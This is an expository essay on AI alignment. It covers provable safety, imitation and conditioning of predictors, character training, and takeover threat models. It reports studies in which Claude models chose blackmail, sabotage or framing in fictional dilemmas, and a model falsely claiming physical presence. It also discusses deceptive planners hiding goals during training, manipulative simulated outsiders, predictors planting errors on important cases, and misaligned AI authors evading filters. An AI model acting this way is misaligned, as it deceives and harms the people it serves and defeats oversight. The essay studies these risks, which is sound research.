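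The laboratory makes a sequence only if the verifier approves it. The AI that proposes sequences can remain a black box, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how it works. The proposal also answers Bob's complaint that a provability oracle is useless, because the laboratory gets a sequence it can use. But the box has far more freedom than one that outputs a single bit. If the specification omits some kind of harm, nothing else stops the box from causing it.

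Each part can be stronger or weaker. A weak world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and a weak verifier might only run tests. Stronger versions use world models that experts have fully audited and verifiers that produce proofs. Specifications are rated from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that covers everything people want in every situation). Christiano's approval loop would be at level 2, where an AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. His formal definition of considered judgment is meant to reach level 7.

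### Is the world too complicated?

One objection is that nobody can describe the world accurately enough for a proof about it to mean much. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which favours formal methods, stresses that their guarantees are only as good as the model they rely on. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover even though they were valid.

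Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives at least 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only about 14% for one of 2,000. The formula is honest about the problem, but it means that long plans need extremely accurate models. Somebody also has to know ε, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never happened before.

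They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that if such plans are possible, so are accurate models of the world. This is a good argument that such models can exist, but the proposal requires models that people can understand and audit. An AI might predict people very well in a way that nobody can follow, as in the example of the vault and the diamond.

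Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model human behaviour in a way that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI's output to be safe in every case. That works when people have few relevant options, but the range is enormous for an assistant that sends emails. If it includes a reader doing something terrible in response to a polite reminder, no reminder is provably safe. If the builders exclude that reaction, the proof depends on their judgment of people.

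Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down where regulators and the public can challenge them. This is true, and a good reason to write assumptions down, but it gives no reason to expect a strong guarantee.

### Who defines harm?

The specification has the same difficulty Christiano found in the conference example. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how to require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a powerful AI searches for outputs that satisfy the measure.

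They respond that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification too. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to build a reward maximizer, but the approval loop doesn't need one because its questions are in ordinary language. The builder has to trust the box's interpretation instead, and so must choose between a precise statement that may be wrong and a vague one that the box may misinterpret.

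A more convincing reply is that many useful specifications don't mention harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make listed pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places. Each of these would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, without making the AI any more aligned.

### Can anyone find the proofs?

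In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist work. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and the recent results in mathematics and on zlib have largely confirmed this.

Proving something about a large neural network is harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. A better prover would not be enough, because these systems, unlike zlib, have no agreed statement of what they should do on every input. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power can't remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe.

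This limit matters less if builders can reject whatever they can't verify. The DNA laboratory needs proofs only for the harmless sequences it makes, not for every harmless sequence. But rejecting an output is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. They would give such a system a simpler backup that can bring it to a safe state, and monitor it for signs that the world model is wrong.

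Proofs seem most useful for the parts of an assistant that have clear rules, such as its permissions and the software around it. They are much less useful for deciding what it should write in an email.

### True answers that do harm

Even a proof of exactly the right statement can be dangerous if an attacker has it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. A proof checker would not reject a correct description of them, but an attacker could use that description to read private data.

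One of Aaronson's readers had raised this problem with the genie. Its user could ask for somebody's email password, and the answer would be very easy to check.

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. But they told the public that the weaknesses exist and that they don't affect the new "post-quantum" encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics. The public therefore got something close to the output of a provability oracle, a short answer without the proof. Even that was useful, because it gave organizations another reason to change their encryption quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

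So Bob was wrong to call a single bit useless, at least when people know which question matters. He was right to worry about what an answer can do outside the box, because attackers who learn only that the answer is "yes" know that a weakness is worth looking for, even if the proof has been destroyed. Somebody has to decide which theorems the box may work on and who may see the results. In this case the two companies chose what to test, and they consulted the US government about what to disclose and when only after they had found the weaknesses.

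## How is a next-token predictor turned into an assistant?

A next-token predictor needs only a text to continue, unlike a formal answerer, which needs an exactly stated question. An ordinary program generates text by sampling one token from the predictor's probabilities, adding it to the text and calling the predictor again. The predictor is only guaranteed to give accurate probabilities, so the builder has to find something to predict that would also be useful.

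There are four main ways to do this. The table applies them to a conference chair with nine late reviews.

| Construction | What the predictor predicts | What the program does about the late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the user | The chair's next action | Sends the email the chair would have typed |
| Copy a user who has help | The next action of a chair with AI assistants | Sends the email the chair would have written after an AI had looked up each reviewer's record |
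| Predict the verdict | What the chair would say about a proposed action | Sends a proposed email if the chair would approve it |
| Condition the predictor | How a chosen text continues | Continues the correspondence of an excellent organizer who is about to write to late reviewers |

### Copying the user

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls the first construction a copycat. To make sense of what the user would do "in the AI's situation", he imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the machine's own. The user may know things that the machine's sensors don't detect, but the predictor can still predict the user's commands from the sensor readings.

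A perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't work out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano thought this was an exceptionally simple way to rule out most catastrophes. But machines and people have different abilities, so real copies will be imperfect, and an imperfect copy can behave very differently from what the user wants.

His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over just as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot matches the human most closely if it knocks the pile over every time.

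One such measure is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under one distribution than under the other. Let p be the probability that the robot stacks the blocks slowly. Averaging over the robot's behaviour gives

D(robot ‖ human) = p ln(p / 0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.05).

The 0 is there because the human never stacks slowly. If p is above 0, the first term is infinite. If p is 0, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0, so a robot that always fails gets the best score.

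Averaging over the human's behaviour instead gives

D(human ‖ robot) = 0.95 ln(0.95 / 0) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / (1 − p)).

This divergence is infinite for every p because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, so minimizing it doesn't favor a robot that always succeeds over one that always fails. Ordinary next-token training minimizes this second kind of divergence, averaged over text that people wrote.

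A few slow demonstrations would barely help. If the human took 10 seconds once in every thousand attempts, the robot with the lowest divergence on the first measure would succeed only about 2% of the time. The user wants a slow success every time, but the human doesn't behave that way. So Christiano concluded that builders can't guarantee that the machine will do only what its user would do, and that they shouldn't want such a guarantee.

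A language model can type anything a person can, including descriptions of actions it can't perform. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that promised a customer it would deliver products in person, and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model reproduced what a human shopkeeper might well have written, though it couldn't deliver anything in person.

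Christiano suggested a fix in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human does the task in a way that the machine can copy, while a second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell their work apart. The human and the machine each try to pass for the other, but the human must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, the human would slow down to 10 seconds so that the robot could match a successful attempt. Training rewards the machine only for being hard to tell from the human, not for stacking the blocks, so it gains nothing by using methods the human wouldn't.

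With the repair, the machine only learns tasks that it and the human can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns no way of moving. The human also has to understand what the evaluator looks for, and may need help from other AIs to do so.

### Copying a user who has help

The second construction lets the human use one AI to produce the demonstrations that train another. Suppose an AI already controls the robot's basic movements and the human only decides which block goes where. Every demonstration is then a 10-second stack the robot can perform, so the mismatch disappears. Likewise, a conference chair could use an AI that looks up the rules to help answer authors, and a new model could learn to write the finished replies directly.

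This also raises the limit on what imitation can achieve, because a chair with good assistants may run a better conference than any chair alone. Iterated amplification repeats the same step many times, and unnoticed mistakes can build up in both approaches.

### Predicting the verdict

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. The human in the blocks example never stacks slowly, but would approve of a robot that did. The third construction therefore works like the approval loop, with a predictor in place of the answerer. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a version that occasionally consults a real overseer, which gives the predictor a concrete event to predict.

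Before each decision, the system flips a heavily biased coin that comes up heads, for example, 0.001% of the time. Only on heads does it consult a human, who gets the relevant background and can take hours to answer. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on the verdict it would expect from the human if the coin had come up heads. The scheme resembles the oracle scored only on erased answers, which also learns from rare, random checks.

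Out of a million decisions, a person would review about ten. At two hours each, this would take 20 hours, whereas spending one minute on every decision would take more than 16,000 hours. Since the verdict can arrive long after the decision, the overseer could also be a committee, or in principle a whole electorate.

As in the conference example, people are there to handle cases that simple rules miss. A trading program that buys any asset whose price will probably rise tomorrow may buy one that the authorities are about to freeze, unless it predicts that its overseer would object.

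A machine can't learn much from ten consultations alone. If its predictions were wrong 1% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that the ten cases included no errors. Christiano expected a capable predictor to learn mostly from other evidence. For example, someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen it happen. A weaker system needs more consultations, but many machines can share them. A thousand machines that each make a million decisions would produce about 10,000 consultations.

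If the predictor is very good, each failure is either a rare wrong prediction or a mistake the overseer would also have made. A weak predictor may miss things a person would catch, though Christiano argued that it would not fail by having different preferences. To check whether an AI is good enough, he proposed recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and seeing whether the AI or a human better predicts their conclusions. This is a fair test for decisions people make in a hurry, but it doesn't show that the AI will act on the conclusion it predicts. Christiano acknowledged that every form of oversight depends on the system cooperating.

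### Choosing the text to continue

The first three constructions need a predictor of a particular person. A base model has learned from a vast range of writing, so a builder can instead look for a text that would probably continue with useful work. This is called conditioning, after conditional probability:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt).

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explored how far this could go. They recommended predicting the most useful things humans might write, and used research on AI alignment as their test case. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction, because articles with such titles seldom contain a full solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, it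 wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present one.

The model is only predicting an article that *claims* to solve the problem. Builders can condition on observations, such as a title, but not on facts, such as whether the solution works. In the vault example, they could condition on the camera showing a diamond but not on the diamond being there. The experiment is also slightly harder to interpret because this version of GPT-3.5 had received further training on human feedback. An earlier base model mostly repeated itself.

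Adding observations to the prompt can narrow down what kind of document the model predicts. As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 documents with a certain title is serious research and the rest are jokes, fiction or sales talk. If signed endorsements from experts appear on half of the serious documents but only one in 1,000 of the others, adding the endorsements to the prompt raises the chance that the document is serious research from 0.1% to about 33%. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest labelling training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that a builder can ask for a page from a reliable site.

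The predictor may still infer an explanation for the prompt that nobody intended. If a prompt mentions that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model whose training data included his Bay Area upbringing might infer an earthquake. The predictor might also infer that a very unlikely prompt is a request somebody typed into a language model, and the most likely continuation could then be more of the request.

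A predictor may also be unable to write anything that nobody could write yet. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote as if it were in the present even when they told it to write from the future. A related model often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. They thought training on texts in chronological order might help. More cautiously, they suggest using conditioning only for work that people could plausibly have done. Beyond that level, an AI becomes the more likely author, which creates the dangers discussed in the next section.

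### The first prompted assistants

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) used conditioning to make a general assistant that was meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt with 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They added a user's request at the end and let the model predict the assistant's reply.

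Two of the researchers wrote the prompt quickly, before they had any tests to tailor it to. None of its example conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The examples evidently suggested a kind of character, and the models predicted what such a character would do in new situations.

Larger models benefited more from the prompt. Without it, bigger models produced more toxic text, but with it, toxicity tended to fall as models grew. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, apparently because it confused them, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better. The larger models' improvement was encouraging because people had worried that making models safer would make them less capable.

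A long prompt takes up space and computing power every time somebody uses the model. Simply training on the text of the prompt doesn't have the same effect. If a model reads the numbers from 1 to 63, it expects 64 next. If it trains on that list and then starts with an empty page, it has no particular reason to begin with 64. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a new model to behave without the prompt as the old one did with it. The training minimizes

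L(θ) = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ gives the old model's probabilities and p_θ the new model's. This avoids the robot's difficulty because the new model starts as a copy of the old one and can produce everything the old one can.

It worked nearly as well as the prompt. When people compared replies from the two versions, they preferred the prompted model's about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the prompt worked slightly better.

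Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough. A prompted model might imply that it could book a flight because a helpful person could, even though it should be honest about its abilities. They also found that learning from people's rankings of answers worked much better than imitation when quality was a matter of degree. Training on human preferences soon became standard, but developers continued to work on the character that the first prompt had described only briefly.

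### Demonstrations and reasons

The obvious way to make a character permanent is to train the predictor on conversations in which an assistant behaves well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that such training can have surprisingly little effect. In fictional dilemmas where an AI could get its way through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, it still did so 15% of the time.

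They had much more success when they generated the training examples with added instructions in the prompt, such as to act openly and follow established rules, and removed those instructions before training. This is close to context distillation, except that the new model learns from sampled replies instead of full probabilities. The replies now tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

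Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. This is stronger evidence that the model learned something general, because giving advice looks very different from reading a company's email and deciding whether to blackmail an engineer.

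### Building a character from documents

Developers can also train a model on documents that describe the assistant character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues see an assistant as a character that the model has learned to predict, and they think documents like these give the model more evidence about what that character is like.

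Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude resorted to blackmail because, in situations its safety training hadn't covered, it treated the prompt as the start of a drama and predicted what an AI in one would do. In support, they found that the model behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. So they trained a base model on documents about the character they wanted, along with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

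The documents were based on a written specification. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and states that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Researchers outside the companies can now study such methods too. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presented the first open version of character training and used it to give three models 11 different personas, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. The malevolent persona shows that the technique can produce harmful characters as well as good ones.

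The effect of documents also appears when researchers control all of a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then asked each one to choose between a safe and an unsafe action for an AI in thousands of invented situations.

| Training text | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
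| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on misaligned AIs | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% documents on aligned AIs | 9% |

The documents described situations like those in the questions, which made the test easier. But on other questions, without matching documents, the last model still made unsafe choices only 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the first. Adding the documents only in the final tenth of training gave most of the benefit. After all the models had the same further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% for the last model and 34% for the first.

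However, after the further training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps documents about either kind of behaviour, aligned or misaligned, help partly by making a model familiar with the difference.

A model can generate its own training data from a specification. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had an open Qwen model invent pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether the AI had permission to act. The same model wrote the grading criteria, answered each question up to 16 times while it could see the specification, and graded the answers. It then trained on the best answers without seeing the specification. The rate of unethical actions in the blackmail test and two similar tests fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, and a score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8. Reinforcement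 learning with the same material reduced the rate of unethical actions only to 9.0%. A model that grades its own answers will miss errors it can't recognize, but these results come from other researchers' tests, which involved long tasks quite unlike the short conversations in training.

However, the wording of a specification does little to predict the side effects of training on it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on single values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how the models' adherence to the other values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these changes (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Similarity between the model's internal activity when applying each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45, but nobody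 can measure that activity in a black box.

### How firmly does the character hold?

Other researchers have found the effects of documents less durable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up on the work by Tice and colleagues. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when OpenAI trained the models to reason, and the models showed no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

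Baines and colleagues ran experiments in an invented world where an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow a charter. The charter favours qualified crews that have had the fewest runs that year, and it has no rule about price. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

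Next they repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the AI chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still stated the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

"Choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 training examples, while "follow the charter" fits only 98% of them, so the training data favoured choosing the cheapest crew. In practice, developers can't easily keep out examples like the other 2%. An assistant receives the same kind of lesson when it gets credit for finishing a task by bending a rule.

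Another of their experiments is harder to explain away, because the documents and the later examples didn't conflict. The documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the examples demonstrated only five. The model then followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that wasn't trained on documents about the charter. For a model from another family, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two rules without showing an AI following them.

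Baines and colleagues used simple settings, mostly ran each experiment once, and expect AI companies to have better methods. Still, their results fit reasonably well with Anthropic's. Documents seem to help when later training supports the character or leaves its motives open. They are much less reliable when a few examples contradict them, or when a rule appears only as a description.

### What an overseer can check

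A predictor gives probabilities for texts it hasn't written, and an overseer can use these to see which of two replies it favours. Long replies are less probable than short ones, so Askell and colleagues measured how much the question raised the probability of each reply:

log [P(reply | question) / P(reply)].

Suppose a vague reply has a probability of 0.010 after the question and 0.005 without it, while a careful reply has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 without it. The vague reply is more probable, but the question makes it only twice as likely, while making the careful reply 20 times as likely.

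The overseer can also find out what kind of author the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, and it ended by crediting the article to an "AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it gave the name Sophia. An overseer could insert "This article was written by" at several points and read the probabilities of the names that follow. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest checking how likely a model considers an event before building a prompt around it. These probabilities are easiest to interpret in a base model. Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure whether a model still works as a predictor after training on human feedback.

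The builder can easily test a copycat on unseen data by holding back some of the chair's emails and measuring how well the model predicts them. A character is harder to test because training on cases similar to those in the test can make the test unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on examples modelled on their test dilemmas lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the model on broader alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

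An overseer can also change one detail of the context and run the same decision again. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the crew the charter called for cost than the cheapest one. As the price rose, the model trained only on examples where the two choices agreed kept following the charter, while the model that had seen the 2% of examples where they conflicted stopped following it. This difference had not shown up in conversation. A conference chair could run the same test by giving the assistant a late review from an unknown student, then the identical case with a major sponsor's name on it, and comparing the two emails.

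## Is an assistant made from a predictor safe?

A conference chair can test an assistant on paired reviews, but tests can't cover everything it might do once people rely on it. The main reason to trust an assistant made from a predictor is that a predictor has very few goals. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* describes an ideal predictor whose only goal is to give accurate probabilities for the next token. If it adjusted its answers to bring about some later event, such as staying switched on, its probabilities would be slightly wrong and it would no longer be an ideal predictor. It also has no reason to resist when the ordinary program around it shuts it down.

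Such a predictor can still write something harmful. If a text seems to be written by a schemer, an accurate continuation contains the schemer's next move. The essay argues that builders would probably have to make several mistakes to end up with a dangerous plan, whereas a machine that searches freely for high reward tends to find something strange by default. It also argues that predictors should be easier to inspect, because hiding how they reach an answer wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

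### Would a good copy of a person take over the world?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the bolder claim, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that an advanced predictor trained to imitate people should be very unlikely to take control of humanity and let everyone die. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people.

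In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's 2024 draft, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators would be safe, but only because he expected them not to be very powerful. He didn't accept the draft's argument. People may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't, he pointed out, so we can't infer from history what they would do with the chance. Vasco Grilo replied that most people stop chasing power long before they could take over the world, and so would a good copy. For example, he said, someone with $10 million would rather invest it safely than take big risks to reach $10 trillion. Barnett thought that at least 10% of people would probably take the $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could.

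Barnett's objection weakens the first half of the argument, because nobody knows how an ordinary person would behave if they had an assistant's speed and millions of copies of themselves. The second half is stronger, since people who want power usually want other people to be alive to recognize it. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want humanity to die out, and that an AI could imitate them. Builders can avoid this by choosing whom their AI imitates, but they can't stop somebody else from choosing badly.

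### A planner inside the predictor

Much of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers arguments that an imitator could contain a planner with goals of its own. They reconstruct three of these:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about next. The part of the system that makes these decisions has a goal, accurate prediction, and could pursue it better if it controlled all the world's resources.
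- In 2023 he added that a machine able to simulate a person making plans must itself contain the ability to plan.
- Hubinger and others described in 2019 a planner that behaves well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once people put the system to use. They were writing about reward maximizers, but some researchers apply the argument to imitators too.

The second argument is the easiest to answer. Suppose a predictor works out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured. It has computed a plan, but it hasn't sent any emails. It uses the plan only to predict what the person will do.

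Cohen and Hutter answer the first argument by asking what the planner would know about the effects of its choices. It could use a simple model that covers only the computation it is part of, in which its choices about what to attend to affect how good the prediction is. Or it could use a larger model, in which the computation runs on a machine on Earth and an unusual choice might affect the outside world through the hardware. Both models fit its experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects until it finishes. A learner that favors simple explanations would choose the first model, and the planner would then have no reason to try to affect the outside world, because its model includes no way to do so.

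Cohen and Hutter respond to the objection that the planner must know a lot about Earth to predict people, and that Earth includes the computer. They argue that knowing about the computer isn't enough, because to compare its options the planner has to work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make. Its model must therefore connect each possible choice to the state of that particular machine, which makes the model more complicated without improving its predictions.

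Their reply is convincing for a planner that training has shaped only to predict the next token. It is somewhat less reassuring for language models, because their training text explains in detail how people train and use them. The connection may therefore be easier to learn than Cohen and Hutter suggest. Hubinger and colleagues think that any competent predictor will probably need some kind of planner to manage its time and attention. In their view, builders must make sure this planner has the right goal, which they consider achievable but don't take for granted.

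Cohen and Hutter argue that the planner that hides its goal wouldn't survive training. The network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner only has to approve that part's answer every time, which takes no planning. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to improve its predictions, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design future networks.

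### Simulated outsiders who plant errors

Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in another universe could manipulate a good predictor. Such a predictor compares many explanations of its data and gives the most weight to simple ones that fit. One possible explanation is that these beings are broadcasting the data. They hope that a predictor somewhere is simulating them as one of its explanations. They broadcast exactly the data it has seen, so that it gives this explanation more weight, and then insert a few errors that would lead people to build an AI that serves the beings.

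The outsiders would exist only as a hypothesis inside the predictor. Christiano thought a predictor might give this hypothesis significant weight because "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a simple idea. According to Cohen and Hutter, he thought the argument could be correct for the advanced AI people will actually build, but was unlikely to be.

They reply that including the outsiders doesn't make an explanation of the data simpler. The outsiders can't see our world, so they have to pick it by luck from all the worlds worth influencing, then pick the right place in it to copy data from. A direct explanation has to specify the same world and place, but it can leave out the outsiders.

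Suppose, for illustration, that the direct explanation takes 350 bits: 50 to describe what makes a world worth influencing, 200 to pick out ours and 100 to pick out the place. If describing the outsiders and their scheme takes 80 bits instead of those 50, their explanation takes 380. Each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so the 30 extra bits leave the outsiders with about a billionth of the direct explanation's weight.

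The result depends on whether the outsiders take more bits to describe. If they took only 40, their explanation would have about 1,000 times the weight of the direct one. Nobody can calculate the real numbers, but Cohen and Hutter point out that if the outsiders were the simpler explanation, we should also believe that such beings are producing everything we see.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a version to which part of this reply doesn't apply. A misaligned AI in our own future might run many simulations of today's predictor in order to influence it. This AI would already know which world to simulate, so it wouldn't need luck. Careful prompts can't rule this out, because anything in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. They would like a predictor to model its data as coming from one specific physical process, such as collecting web pages. They think builders would probably have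 to look inside the predictor to be confident that it models its data this way.

Both versions need a predictor that searches a very wide range of explanations for its data. That describes an idealized learner much better than a language model, so this danger seems less pressing than the ones that follow.

### Earning points on trivia

The outsiders would need only a few errors, which a contract about average performance allows. Christiano described how a predictor could gain points by doing better than a person on predictions that don't matter, then give them up by doing worse on the few that do.

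For example, suppose a person trying to predict 10,000 of a conference chair's decisions would get 1,000 wrong, while a predictor would get only 300 wrong, all on trivia such as greetings and room numbers. If the predictor also got the 50 largest payments wrong, it would still make 650 fewer mistakes than the person.

A stronger contract prevents this by requiring the predictor to do at least as well as the person on every kind of case that somebody could pick out in advance. The predictor in the example would break this contract, because the person would do better on the large payments. Christiano's contract for answerers already has this stronger form.

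However, it is hard to show that a learned system meets such a contract on rare cases. Guarantees in online learning typically allow a shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of cases. Ignoring other factors, that allows 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions (1%), about 7 in 50 payments (14%), and 2 in 4 life-and-death decisions (50%). The stronger contract therefore helps most when important decisions are common enough to learn from.

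### When the likely author is an AI

Even a perfectly honest predictor could be dangerous if it predicted text by a misaligned AI. The more impressive the research a builder asks the predictor for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game was most likely the work of exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022.

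Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let a be the probability that a powerful misaligned AI is already at work and able to produce whatever document the builder asks for. Let h be the probability that people would produce the document if there were no such AI. Once the predictor conditions on the document existing, the probability that the AI wrote it is

a / [a + (1 − a) × h].

All the numbers in this table are invented, with a set to 1 in 10,000.

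| Document the builder asks for | h | Probability of a misaligned AI author |
|---|---|---|
| A competent survey of AI safety research | 1 in 2 | 0.02% |
| An important new result this year | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| A solution to a major open problem this year | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| A full solution to AI alignment this year | 1 in a million | 99% |

The AI becomes the more likely author once the request is less probable than the AI itself. If a rises to 1 in 100, the important new result has about a 50% chance of coming from a misaligned AI. The formula leaves out aligned AIs, which could also write superhuman research. The danger is smaller if the predictor assigns them a much higher probability than misaligned ones. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the method is then safe only in a world where AI was probably going to turn out well anyway.

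A predictor that imitates a malign superintelligence could be unsafe even if it isn't superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues ask us to imagine a human researcher who does their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even though they are only human.

Cohen and Hutter reply to a story by Branwen in which a model comes to see itself as a superintelligent character destined to take over. They argue that a human author can write about a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out, so an accurate imitation of the author couldn't either. This argument holds if the predictor has learned only from people and predicts text as if a human wrote it. But language models learn from web text, some of which AIs wrote, and builders ask them for work that no human has done.

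### Keeping the author human

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. A builder could add to the prompt evidence that something had held back AI, such as a disaster that destroyed the chip factories. They also suggest having the model predict the work of researchers who survive a nuclear war. But a powerful enough AI could fake the evidence, so no prompt can push the probability of such an AI below the probability that it exists already. Each unusual event also makes the prompt less likely, which can make an AI author more likely.

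Builders could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the predictor learns never to predict an AI. It may not learn this if some AI-written text remains. A misaligned AI could get around this filter by persuading people to write what it wants.

Splitting a large request into modest ones makes each document more plausible, but only if the runs don't build on each other. If the builder puts the results of one run into the next prompt, that prompt shows a year's research appearing overnight, which is evidence that an AI produced it. This is a problem for iterated amplification, which depends on combining and reusing answers. The risk also accumulates over many runs. If each has an independent 1% chance of predicting a misaligned AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 does.

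Their most practical advice is to ask the predictor only for work that a group of very capable people could do in, say, five years. They hope that builders can get this work safely and that it would be enough to help align more powerful systems. One advantage of this limit is that it doesn't depend on an elaborate prompt. But competitors may not accept it, and builders who want a superhuman assistant need another method.

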